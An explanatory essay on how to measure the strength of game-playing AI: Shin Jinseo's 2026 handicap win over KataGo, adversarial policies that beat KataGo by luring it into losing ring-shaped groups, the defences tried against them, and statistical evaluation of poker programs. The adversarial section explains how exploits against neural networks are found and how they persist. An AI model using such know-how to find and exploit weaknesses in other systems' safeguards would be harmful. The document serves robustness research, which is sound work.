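Shin won game 2 on 19 July by 4½ points and game 3 two days later by 11½. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), game 3 had no fierce fight in the middle of the board, and both sides mainly competed for territory. Morse says that Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to simplify the position. He did not use the exploit that had earlier beaten KataGo.

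### A long opening on a smaller board

Go players memorise joseki, corner sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. In game 2 Shin chose the flying knife, which Morse calls the most famous and biggest of the sequences that fill up space. Filling space helps the player who is ahead, even if neither side gains a point, because fewer moves remain in which to lose the lead.

A player who loses an average of 0.15 points a move against the machine would lose 19½ points over 130 moves, more than the 18½-point head start. If the player makes the first 25 moves from memory and loses nothing on them, they lose just under 16 points over the remaining 105 and win by almost three. Shin lost less than this. He finished game 2 with 4½ of his 18½ points left, so he lost about 14 over nearly 150 of his own moves, or 0.09 a move. In game 3 he lost about 7 over 110 moves, or 0.06 a move.

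According to Morse, KataGo went along with it because its search treated the corner as a difficult fight that a human would probably get wrong, while Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo. A simpler explanation may be enough. A program that evaluates moves as though its opponent were equally strong has no reason to avoid an even exchange just because it uses up the board.

Shin's opening helped him win, but KataGo counterattacked in the middle, and Shin said afterwards that he had thought for a while he was losing. He survived a complicated fight, which Morse considers more surprising than the opening.

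### "First human to win a series"

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was one of many headlines that treated the result as a first. After game 2, 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) reported that Shin was the first human to break through KataGo's wall, though its summary mentions the two stones. 이데일리's *신진서, 최강 AI 카타고 꺾었다…1패 뒤 2연승 ‘인간의 역전승’* (2026) called the match the first official contest between the top human and an AI since Lee played AlphaGo ten years earlier, which overlooks Ke Jie's 2017 match.

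An official series win over a top program with two stones was new, but professionals had already won informal games on those terms. Morse says that FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives professionals two stones online, at a minute a move, and wins about 90 percent of the time, slightly less against the very best. A player with a 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two of three about 3 percent of the time, and a player with a 15 percent chance about 6 percent. If those games are the right comparison, Shin's result is surprising and suggests that his strength, the five hours or KataGo's settings made a real difference.

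Go Magic's course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), however, describes the handicap and extra time as an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance, so a 2–1 score either way was the expected result. The organisers had not set out to test whether a human could beat AI on even terms, which Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying is impossible at this point.

Under its conditions, the match put the gap at about two stones. This estimate is very uncertain, because two wins in three games are consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

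### Stones as a measure

Once one side wins almost every even game, further games add little information. A 3–0 result and a 60–0 result both show that the program is better. A handicap makes the outcome uncertain again, so each game provides evidence about how far apart the players are. The natural procedure is to adjust the handicap until each side wins about half the games, then report that handicap. If a program can give two stones this year and three next year under the same conditions, its lead has grown, whereas an even match would have the same winner both times.

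Professionals have played several programs on these terms.

| Games | Stones | Conditions | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol v HanDol, 2019 | 2 | Official match, games 1 and 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Professionals v FineArt | 2 | Informal, a minute a move | About 10 percent |
| BlueSpot test, April 2026 | 3 | Five minutes, then 30 seconds a move | 0 of 1 |
| BlueSpot test, April 2026 | 4 | Same | 1 of 1 |
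| BlueSpot test, April 2026 | 5 | Same | 1 of 3 |
| BlueSpot test, April 2026 | 6 | Same | 2 of 2 |
| Shin v KataGo, 2026 | 2 | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move; KataGo limited to 20 seconds | 2 of 3 |

xela (2026), in *Code Name*, a thread on a Go forum, tallied the BlueSpot games, a public test of professionals against AI. The loss at three stones was on time, and the tally does not identify the players. Even so, a gap of about four or five stones at high speed and about two with five hours to think is a large difference, and it goes in the direction one would expect if slower play helps humans more. "Two stones better than the best human" is therefore incomplete without the time limit.

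Both sides' distance from perfect play can also be estimated in stones. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone (about 14 points) of perfect play because the best programs can barely beat one another. That would put Shin roughly three stones away. But close results between programs are weak evidence of near-perfect play, since programs that learn in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

### Where the handicap misleads

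A program that learned from even games may play badly when it starts behind, as older chess engines did at knight odds. HanDol, made by the South Korean company NHN, beat five of the country's best players in January 2019, according to The Korea Times's *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game* (2021). In December it gave Lee Sedol a two-stone handicap and lost the first game, which CGTN's *South Korean Go master beats AI program* (2019) attributes to an early blunder. It won the second game, which was even, and the third, in which Lee again had two stones. *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), a forum thread, reports that Lee still found it hard to believe that HanDol was strong at handicap Go.

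KataGo has a setting for this problem. Its developers trained it on games between copies with unequal amounts of search, so the copy with more search learned to choose complicated moves that the other would probably misread. The setting resembles contempt in Leela, the chess engine that gives odds. According to Morse, the organisers lowered it for Shin's match, and KataGo played less aggressively than a handicap game requires. He thinks a higher setting would have made the fight in game 2 harder for Shin and might have won KataGo the game. If he is right, the measured gap of two stones partly reflects KataGo's settings. But Morse also thought KataGo's strange opening move in game 1 was extremely unlikely with the setting off, so the program's exact configuration remains somewhat unclear.

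The value of a two-stone handicap depends on komi. A post in *Human vs AI handicap go* (2019), an online discussion, says that Lee apparently had to give HanDol komi even though he took two stones. If the komi was the usual 7½ points, his handicap was worth about seven points less than Shin's, though both matches are recorded as two-stone games.

A head start also changes how the human plays. Live in the Future subtracts Shin's winning margins from the value of his stones and gets a gap of at least 18 points in game 1, 13½ in game 2 and about 7 in game 3. It takes the decline as evidence that the gap depends on playing style. Shin did play very differently after game 1, but the estimates are rough because he deliberately gave up some points to keep the game simple. Morse points out that a loss of 7 points would nearly cancel Black's advantage in an even game without komi, so game 3 seems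 to imply that Shin could hold his own against KataGo there. Morse does not believe this, because Shin's plan depended on starting with a lead he could partly give up, and in an even game he would have to build one.

The sponsors want to repeat the match every year. Morse expects that next time KataGo may be allowed to compute during Shin's turns, with its handicap setting on, while Shin still gets two stones. If Shin loses, the score alone will not show whether he lost because KataGo improved or because the conditions changed.

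## Average and worst-case strength: exploits against Go programs

Shin Jin-seo needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo in 2026. More than three years earlier, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine gave a KataGo-based program nine stones and won. Pelrine is a far weaker player than Shin, but he knew of a flaw that ordinary play almost never exposes and steered the game towards it.

A program's average-case strength is its score against typical opponents. Its worst-case strength is its score against the opponent best suited to beat it. If s_i is the program's expected score against opponent i, and w_i is the share of its games against that opponent, then

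average-case strength = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n

worst-case strength = the smallest of s_1, s_2, …, s_n

Ratings reflect average results, so a weakness that few opponents can exploit hardly affects them. Suppose a program scores 99 percent against ordinary players but 10 percent against people who know a certain trick, and one opponent in a thousand knows it. Its average score is 0.999 × 99 + 0.001 × 10 = 98.9 percent, which lowers its Elo rating by about 15 points, while its worst-case score falls from 99 percent to 10 percent.

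In Go, the best-suited opponent could in principle be a perfect player, who would beat any existing program nearly every time. It is therefore more informative to ask how weak an opponent can be, or how little computation its training can take, while still winning reliably. Any such opponent gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, which researchers can estimate much more precisely in poker.

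### Training an adversary

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether KataGo, a top Go program, had easily exploited weaknesses. They trained an adversarial policy, a strategy whose only purpose is to beat one particular system. There was some reason to expect that KataGo would have no such weaknesses, because it learned by playing millions of games against itself, and in idealised versions of this process the player ends up with a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

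KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search then looks ahead, adding one position with each step, or visit, and more visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated that the version they attacked, the strongest at the time, passed the best human at about 128 visits a move. At 512 visits they put its rating at about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top-ranked human. They derived this rating from a chain of games between programs, starting with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. This method assumes that a program's results against some opponents predict its results against others. That is reasonable when all the programs play normal Go, but their attack shows that the assumption can fail badly when an opponent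 plays abnormally.

The researchers could query KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights. KataGo is open source, so anyone can get the same access by downloading it.

The adversary started from a random network and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from both sides would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program assumes that its opponent chooses moves as it does.

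An adversary starting as a random network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn very slowly. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the newest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

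Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the computer rules then score the board as it stands. KataGo passed while some of the adversary's stones were still in its territory, so the territory didn't count. Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them, which makes the failure less interesting, although KataGo did lose under the rules it had trained on. The trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits of search per move. When they prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

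They then trained a new adversary against the modified program, and this one won by capturing stones. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and an earlier version trained with about half as much won 94 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

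### The ring

In a typical game, the adversary plays poor moves from the start, and by move 10 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is over 90 percent. The adversary then places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where they look dead. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. From about move 74 the adversary slowly encircles the ring from outside. In the game that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, KataGo could have saved the ring at any time up to move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

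More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win but had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits a move, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits for each.

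David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post from February 2023. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass subtotals along the stones. If the stones to the east have three liberties and a stone has one of its own, it passes a count of four to the west. This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the subtotals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A ring with six liberties might register as having twelve or more, and a group with that many liberties doesn't need defending.

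Programmers make the same mistake when they write a recursive count and forget to mark the points they have already visited. Counting correctly takes more of the network's capacity. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the correct count. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and cause no trouble.

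Wu was over 70 percent confident in the general explanation. The best evidence for it is that KataGo's error tends to disappear when someone edits the position to break the ring without changing anything else that matters. Wang and colleagues found the same with pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an analysis of the program Leela Zero, suggests looking at eyes, the enclosed empty points inside a group, instead of liberties. A group with two eyes cannot be captured, so a network that counted part of one eye several times would treat a ring that can be captured as permanently alive.

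Some of this was known before the attack. Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that the weakness first came to light in about 2020 or 2021 and that the other programs he tested at the time shared it. Wang and colleagues developed a reliable way to win by exploiting this known misjudgment.

### Losing to beginners, winning by hand

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 36½ and 65½ points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. In its games against humans, it planned as though its opponents were KataGo, which may have lost it some points, but hardly enough to matter here. By the Elo formula, its 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead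 of about 620 points, which would put it above 5,000 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. The results are extremely non-transitive, since novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without computer help while he played. He builds a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, loosely surrounds the surrounding stones, and takes away their liberties while the program plays elsewhere. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

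He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. In the fifteenth he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Fourteen wins in 15 are consistent with a true win rate as low as about 68 percent, still far higher than any professional's against such a program in normal play. He also won after giving the program handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A top professional given nine stones would beat any opponent almost every time. Against Leela Zero he won six of nine games at 4,096 visits, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including FineArt. Anti-computer chess, by contrast, only worked for players who were already close to the machine in strength.

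### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from ring positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The old adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that searched only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training compute by about half, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits a move.

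In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. In the first, a program and an adversary took turns improving for nine rounds, with the program playing 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary. By the end, it lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The second was a Go program built on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly and so might not make the counting error that Wu described. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the results of both studies.

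| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits a move by the program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same | Same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, with ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same | Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023 | "Gift" attack, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
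| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | New "atari" ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so in every row for KataGo's own networks, it has several times the search it would need to beat the best humans at normal Go. The transformer program is weaker and needs far more search to match the best humans.

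The gift attack depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently for nothing, and the rule then prohibits the recapture KataGo needs. Search mostly neutralises both this attack and the atari attack, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The larger-ring attack still won more than half of its games at 65,536 visits.

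Comparisons between rows are only rough because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time. The 2024 network did worse at 65,536 visits than the 2023 one, but it faced a different adversary, so this doesn't show that KataGo became easier to exploit. The 4 percent figure applies only to one attack that stopped improving, and the adversary from the last round did ten times as well at a much higher level of search.

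The gift adversary took 6 percent of the compute that had gone into the network it beat, the atari adversary less than 5 percent, and the last-round adversary 26 percent. Defending against a known attack took less compute than finding it, however, and over the nine rounds the attacker used 18 times as much as the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but their nine rounds were not enough, and the variants that beat the program look almost the same to a human player.

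The transformer result helps test Wu's explanation. The transformer program won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues put it at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78 percent of its games to the ring attack, so the convolutional network cannot be the whole cause. The scarcity of large rings in training games could still be the whole cause, because the transformer also learned by playing itself. Wu had said in 2023 that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues also mention concurrent work on a hybrid of the two network types, which handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

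### KataGo in 2026

KataGo, a project that volunteers run on their own computers, has since switched to transformers itself. According to its training site, the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August 2026, about five weeks after Shin's match. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer, and the developers think training problems are still limiting these networks' strength.

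The ratings don't show whether the weakness remains. They come from about 2.1 million games that KataGo's networks played against one another, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. These networks play in much the same way and would seldom aim for a large ring, so a network could gain hundreds of points without getting any better at handling one. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that Go programs still struggle with circular groups, but the interview is undated and may predate the switch. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested lost badly, but it came from a much smaller project and had no ring positions added to its training, so it is a poor guide to how the current networks would do.

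### Whether any Go program is superhuman

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman in the title of their paper. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the opposite conclusion from the same results. It counts a program as superhuman only if no human can reliably beat it, and strong amateurs can reliably beat the best Go programs.

One commenter suggested that the weakness might be peculiar to KataGo, because the adversary had won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the paper's researchers replied that 3.5 percent was far more than such a weak player should win. Anyone who won that often against the top-ranked human would probably be among the 250 best players in the world, but the adversary loses to novices. It had also trained only against KataGo, and Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand. The commenter withdrew the objection.

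It was harder to settle whether a human had really beaten the program. Critics said that a training run had found the strategy, using 7 to 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training, and that Pelrine had only carried it out. The post's author answered that this was ordinary preparation, because anyone about to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and play any refutation it found of his openings, and nobody would say that the computer had beaten him. One critic replied that it would be a borderline case if the computer had played millions of games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

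The author replied that a player can't memorise millions of games, so the computer has to supply something short enough to remember and general enough to use in new positions. When a human coach does that, people call it strategy. But the author accepted that if a computer discovered that two odd opening moves would make Carlsen play at random, using them wouldn't count as beating him.

Pelrine's method seems much closer to a strategy than to a trick of that kind. It takes judgment over a whole game, and according to the post, most of its readers could not carry it out. The effort needed to find it also matters less than the critics suggest, because anyone can now learn it from published games. However, Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. That suggests people were unlikely to find a reliable way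 to win without the training run.

The critics have a stronger case about normal play. No one who plays ordinary Go comes close to beating these programs on even terms, and even Shin needed a handicap. One commenter called KataGo strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows the weakness.

Wang and colleagues call a program "superhuman" if its rating is higher than that of the best human, which is a measure of average-case strength. KataGo has met that definition for years. The post requires that no person, however well prepared, can beat the program reliably. This standard concerns worst-case strength against human opponents, and KataGo did not meet it in 2023. Tseng and colleagues set a stricter standard, human robustness, under which no person or program should be able to lure the system into a losing blunder that a human would not make. All the programs they tested fail it.

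The post's standard is stricter for programs than for people. Shin counts as the best player in the world because of his results against normal opponents, and nobody has trained an adversary on a million games against a copy of him. Such an adversary might find weaknesses in his play, although the post's author doubts that a generally weak player could exploit a champion in this way. A person who lost a ring of stones would also watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo's network does not change until its developers train it further.

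## Win rate, chance and exploitability: poker

A strong Go program beats people in nearly every even game, so a few games are enough to show which side is better. In poker the cards can favour the weaker player for thousands of hands, and even a match that takes weeks may not show who is better. Average strength is therefore harder to measure in poker than in Go. Worst-case strength is easier to measure, at least in smaller versions of poker, because researchers can calculate it exactly.

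### The game and its unit

Most of the research concerns two-player, or heads-up, Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards. The dealer turns up three public cards together, then two more one at a time. The players bet before the first three and again after each deal. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two cards and the public five wins the pot. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet. In no-limit hold'em players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points from about 10^14 to more than 10^160.

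Before each hand is dealt, one player must put in a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as much. Players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), so that they can compare games at different stakes. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) write in *DeepStack* that a professional should aim to win at least 5 bb/100. They also note that a player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100, because they lose a big blind in half of the hands and a small blind in the other half.

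An edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) is tiny compared with the swings from chance. In the research matches, each player started every hand with 200 big blinds, so losing one all-in pot cancels the expected profit of 4,000 hands. The chip results in *DeepStack* imply a standard deviation of about 240 big blinds per 100 hands, so a player with a true edge of 5 bb/100 would still be losing after 10,000 hands about 42 percent of the time.

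### Balanced and exploitative strategies

If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents can fold to every bet. A good strategy therefore includes some bluffs, in proportions that leave the opponent no profitable reply. A strategy that no opponent can beat on average is called an equilibrium, or balanced, strategy. An exploitative strategy targets a particular opponent's mistakes, winning more against that opponent but possibly losing to others.

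Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a coin game in which a player who always makes the same guess can be exploited. Only the first player sees how the coin lands. The first player can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents for heads and costs 50 cents for tails, or let the second player guess. The first player wins a dollar if the guess is wrong and loses a dollar if it is right. If the second player always guesses heads, the first player can sell on heads, allow a guess on tails, and average 75 cents. If the second player always guesses tails, the first player can do the reverse and average 25 cents. If the second player guesses heads a quarter of the time and tails otherwise, the first player cannot average more than zero.

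Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best able to beat it. The second player's three strategies have exploitabilities of 75 cents, 25 cents and zero. But if the first player sells every coin, the second player never has to guess and all three strategies average zero, so win rates against that opponent don't show which strategy is more exploitable.

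In this game, an exploitable strategy can also win more than a balanced one against some opponents. If the first player always sells heads and plays tails, always guessing tails wins 25 cents a round, while the balanced strategy only breaks even. Once the first player notices and reverses the pattern, always guessing tails loses 25 cents a round.

### Claudico's "statistical tie"

The program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em at a casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Its opponents were four specialists in the game, Bjorn Li, Doug Polk, Dong Kim and Jason Les, who played 20,000 hands each. Together they finished 732,713 chips ahead, a win rate of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015). Ganzfried built Claudico with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie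 Mellon University.

The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* by Spice and Watts (2015), called the result a statistical tie. Suppose that results vary from one block of 100 hands to the next with a standard deviation of 200 big blinds. The match had 800 such blocks, so the standard error of the average, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

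200 / √800 ≈ 7.1 bb/100.

The loss of 9.16 bb/100 is then 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one match in five. The 95 percent interval includes a tie, but it runs from a loss of 23 bb/100, more than four times the win rate a professional aims for, to a gain of nearly 5.

The real match was less noisy than this because the organisers used duplicate scoring. They paired the humans and dealt each hand twice, with one partner holding the cards that Claudico held against the other, so good cards helped both sides equally. According to Ganzfried, the result was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95. If the test was two-sided, the standard error was about 5 bb/100 and the loss was between 1.6 and 2 standard errors. The humans were probably better, though it is unclear by how much. An equivalence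 test with a margin of 5 bb/100 would not have supported a tie, because the estimated loss was itself larger than that.

People drew different conclusions from this number. Spice and Watts quote Sandholm calling even a tie with such players "a tremendous achievement". Science News headlined its report *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game*. Later that year, Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, described the program as the first to compete with the very best humans at no-limit hold'em. Ganzfried, their co-developer, thought the match had been a fairly decisive win for the humans. Polk considered Claudico a good player but not a top one. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalled that poker players had concluded from the 2015 match that AI was far from a threat.

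Moravčík and colleagues cite Claudico's defeat as evidence that programs of its type were behind experts, and later cite the same match to show that 80,000 hands may not be enough to separate players of clearly different skill. Both points are reasonable, but the second weakens the first.

The result also depended on which humans played. Li won at 26 bb/100, Polk at 11 and Kim at 4, while Les lost at 4. Without Li, the humans' lead would have been 3.4 bb/100, and few people would have called it decisive. The four players' reputations also rested on noisy results. Ganzfried mentions a celebrated match in which Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 24.67 bb/100 over 15,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 200, that margin is 1.5 standard errors, so the match was also a statistical tie by the announcement's standard.

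The specialists also adapted to the program. Claudico had computed its strategy in advance for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes, and it treated any other bet as a nearby size it knew. These rounding errors could build up during a hand. In one case, Claudico had put nearly 10,000 chips into the pot but played as though it had put in about 7,000, and it folded a hand that was well worth a call. Polk saw this as its biggest weakness. Partway through the match, the developers also stopped the program from making very large bets in the last betting round, although Kim said afterwards that those bets had been making money.

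### Subtracting luck

Duplicate scoring removes only part of the luck, since two people may bet very differently with the same cards. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced a method that removes much more. Suppose a program and its opponent each have 200 big blinds in the pot with one card to come, and the program has an 80 percent chance of winning. It will win or lose 200, for an average win of 120. AIVAT treats the difference between the result and this average as luck. It subtracts 80 if the program wins and adds 320 if it loses, so the recorded score is 120 either way. These corrections average to zero, because 0.8 × 80 equals 0.2 × 320, so they favour neither side.

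The method makes a similar correction for every deal and for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities its developers know. It also averages over the other private cards that the program would have played the same way. It cannot correct for a person's choices, because nobody knows how often that person would have bluffed.

The method needs a formula or a trained network to estimate what each situation is worth. A poor estimate does not bias the result, but it removes less of the luck. *AIVAT* reports a threefold cut in the standard deviation, which lets researchers reach the same certainty with about a tenth of the hands. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the cut was 68 percent in games that a small program played against itself. With DeepStack's estimates of card values, it was 85 percent.

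### DeepStack's professionals

DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, computes a strategy for the current situation at each decision rather than working out a full strategy in advance, so it can respond to the exact size of a bet. It uses a neural network to estimate what later positions are worth.

Moravčík and colleagues recruited DeepStack's opponents through the International Federation of Poker, accepting only people who described themselves as professionals when they registered. Thirty-three players from 17 countries took part online in late 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and only the best three of those who finished would receive prizes, with a top prize of 5,000 Canadian dollars. Eleven finished, one after the deadline.

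Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands in chips, with a 95 percent interval of ±22. Adjusting for luck with AIVAT gave 48.6 ± 4.0. Narrowing the interval this much by playing more hands would have taken about 30 times as many.

The correction changed individual results far more than the total. Martin Sturc won 51.5 bb/100 in chips over his 3,000 hands, but his AIVAT estimate was a small loss to DeepStack, of 7.0 ± 11.9 bb/100. Three of the eleven players who finished were ahead in chips, and only four had statistically significant losses. After the correction, all eleven were behind, ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

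DeepStack's overall win rate is nearly ten times what a professional aims for, and the weakness of some opponents accounts for much of it. The players who finished lost 39.4 bb/100 on average, and two of them lost about 100, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. The other 22 players lost about 74 over the hands they played. Most had little reason to continue once they had fallen behind, since only three could win a prize. The result is convincing evidence that DeepStack was better than this group, but weaker evidence that it was better than heads-up specialists. Libratus's developers later pointed out that DeepStack's opponents had not specialised in the heads-up game.

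### Libratus and four specialists

In January 2017 Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's successor to Claudico, played 120,000 hands against Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, all heads-up specialists. It finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is a win rate of 14.7 bb/100, and Libratus beat each of the four individually. The match again used duplicate hands. The developers report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4 bb/100 and a 95 percent interval from roughly 7 to 23 bb/100.

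DeepStack's margin was three times as large as Libratus's, and it was about 24 standard errors from zero, compared with fewer than four for Libratus. Neither figure shows that DeepStack was the stronger program, because the margin depends on who played and the number of standard errors depends mostly on how well AIVAT removes luck. Libratus also didn't face Polk and Li, who had won the most against Claudico. But Kim and Les together had been almost exactly level with Claudico over 40,000 hands, and both lost to Libratus, so easier opponents are unlikely to explain the whole change since 2015.

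The players had a good opportunity to find a weakness. Each played 30,000 hands over 20 days, and Brown says in the interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that the organisers gave them a daily log of the cards the program had held. Libratus also changed during the match, as the rules had allowed Deep Blue to do in 1997. Every night it computed better responses to three of the first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most and its strategy covered poorly. The match therefore tested Libratus with nightly updates, and a version without them might have done worse by the third week.

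### Pluribus at a table of six

Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, plays six-player no-limit hold'em, the most common form of the game. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that an equilibrium strategy offers much less protection with six players than with two. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. With more players, there may be many equilibria, and if each player follows a different one, the combination may not be an equilibrium. The researchers therefore aimed for consistent wins against strong humans, so the claim that Pluribus is superhuman depends entirely on its opponent pool.

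In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played five humans at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars. Over 10,000 hands and 12 days, the program won 4.8 bb/100 after AIVAT variance reduction, with a standard error of 2.5. In the second, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won 3.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5.

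| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result, bb/100 | Standard error | Method of reducing luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four heads-up specialists | 80,000 | −9.2 | About 5 | Duplicate hands |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 self-described professionals | 44,852 | +48.6 | 2 | AIVAT |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +14.7 | About 4 | Duplicate hands |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 millionaire professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | +4.8 | 2.5 | AIVAT |
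| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | Two professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | +3.2 | 1.5 | AIVAT |

The p-value in the first experiment was 0.028, but the test was one-sided, so it checked only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-sided test, such as the one the DeepStack team used, gives about 0.055, just short of significance. Claudico's loss was probably about as many standard errors from zero as Pluribus's win, but Carnegie Mellon announced the loss as a statistical tie, while the Pluribus researchers put "superhuman" in their paper's title.

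The second experiment considerably strengthens the case for Pluribus. If the program were only breaking even, the two results together would arise by chance about twice in a thousand times. There is less evidence about the size of its advantage. Facebook AI, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon, wrote that professionals considered the margin decisive. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown described the performance as superhuman, although the win rate was lower than that of Libratus or DeepStack. The lower rate does not mean that Pluribus was weaker, because its opponents were strong and six-player poker differs from heads-up play.

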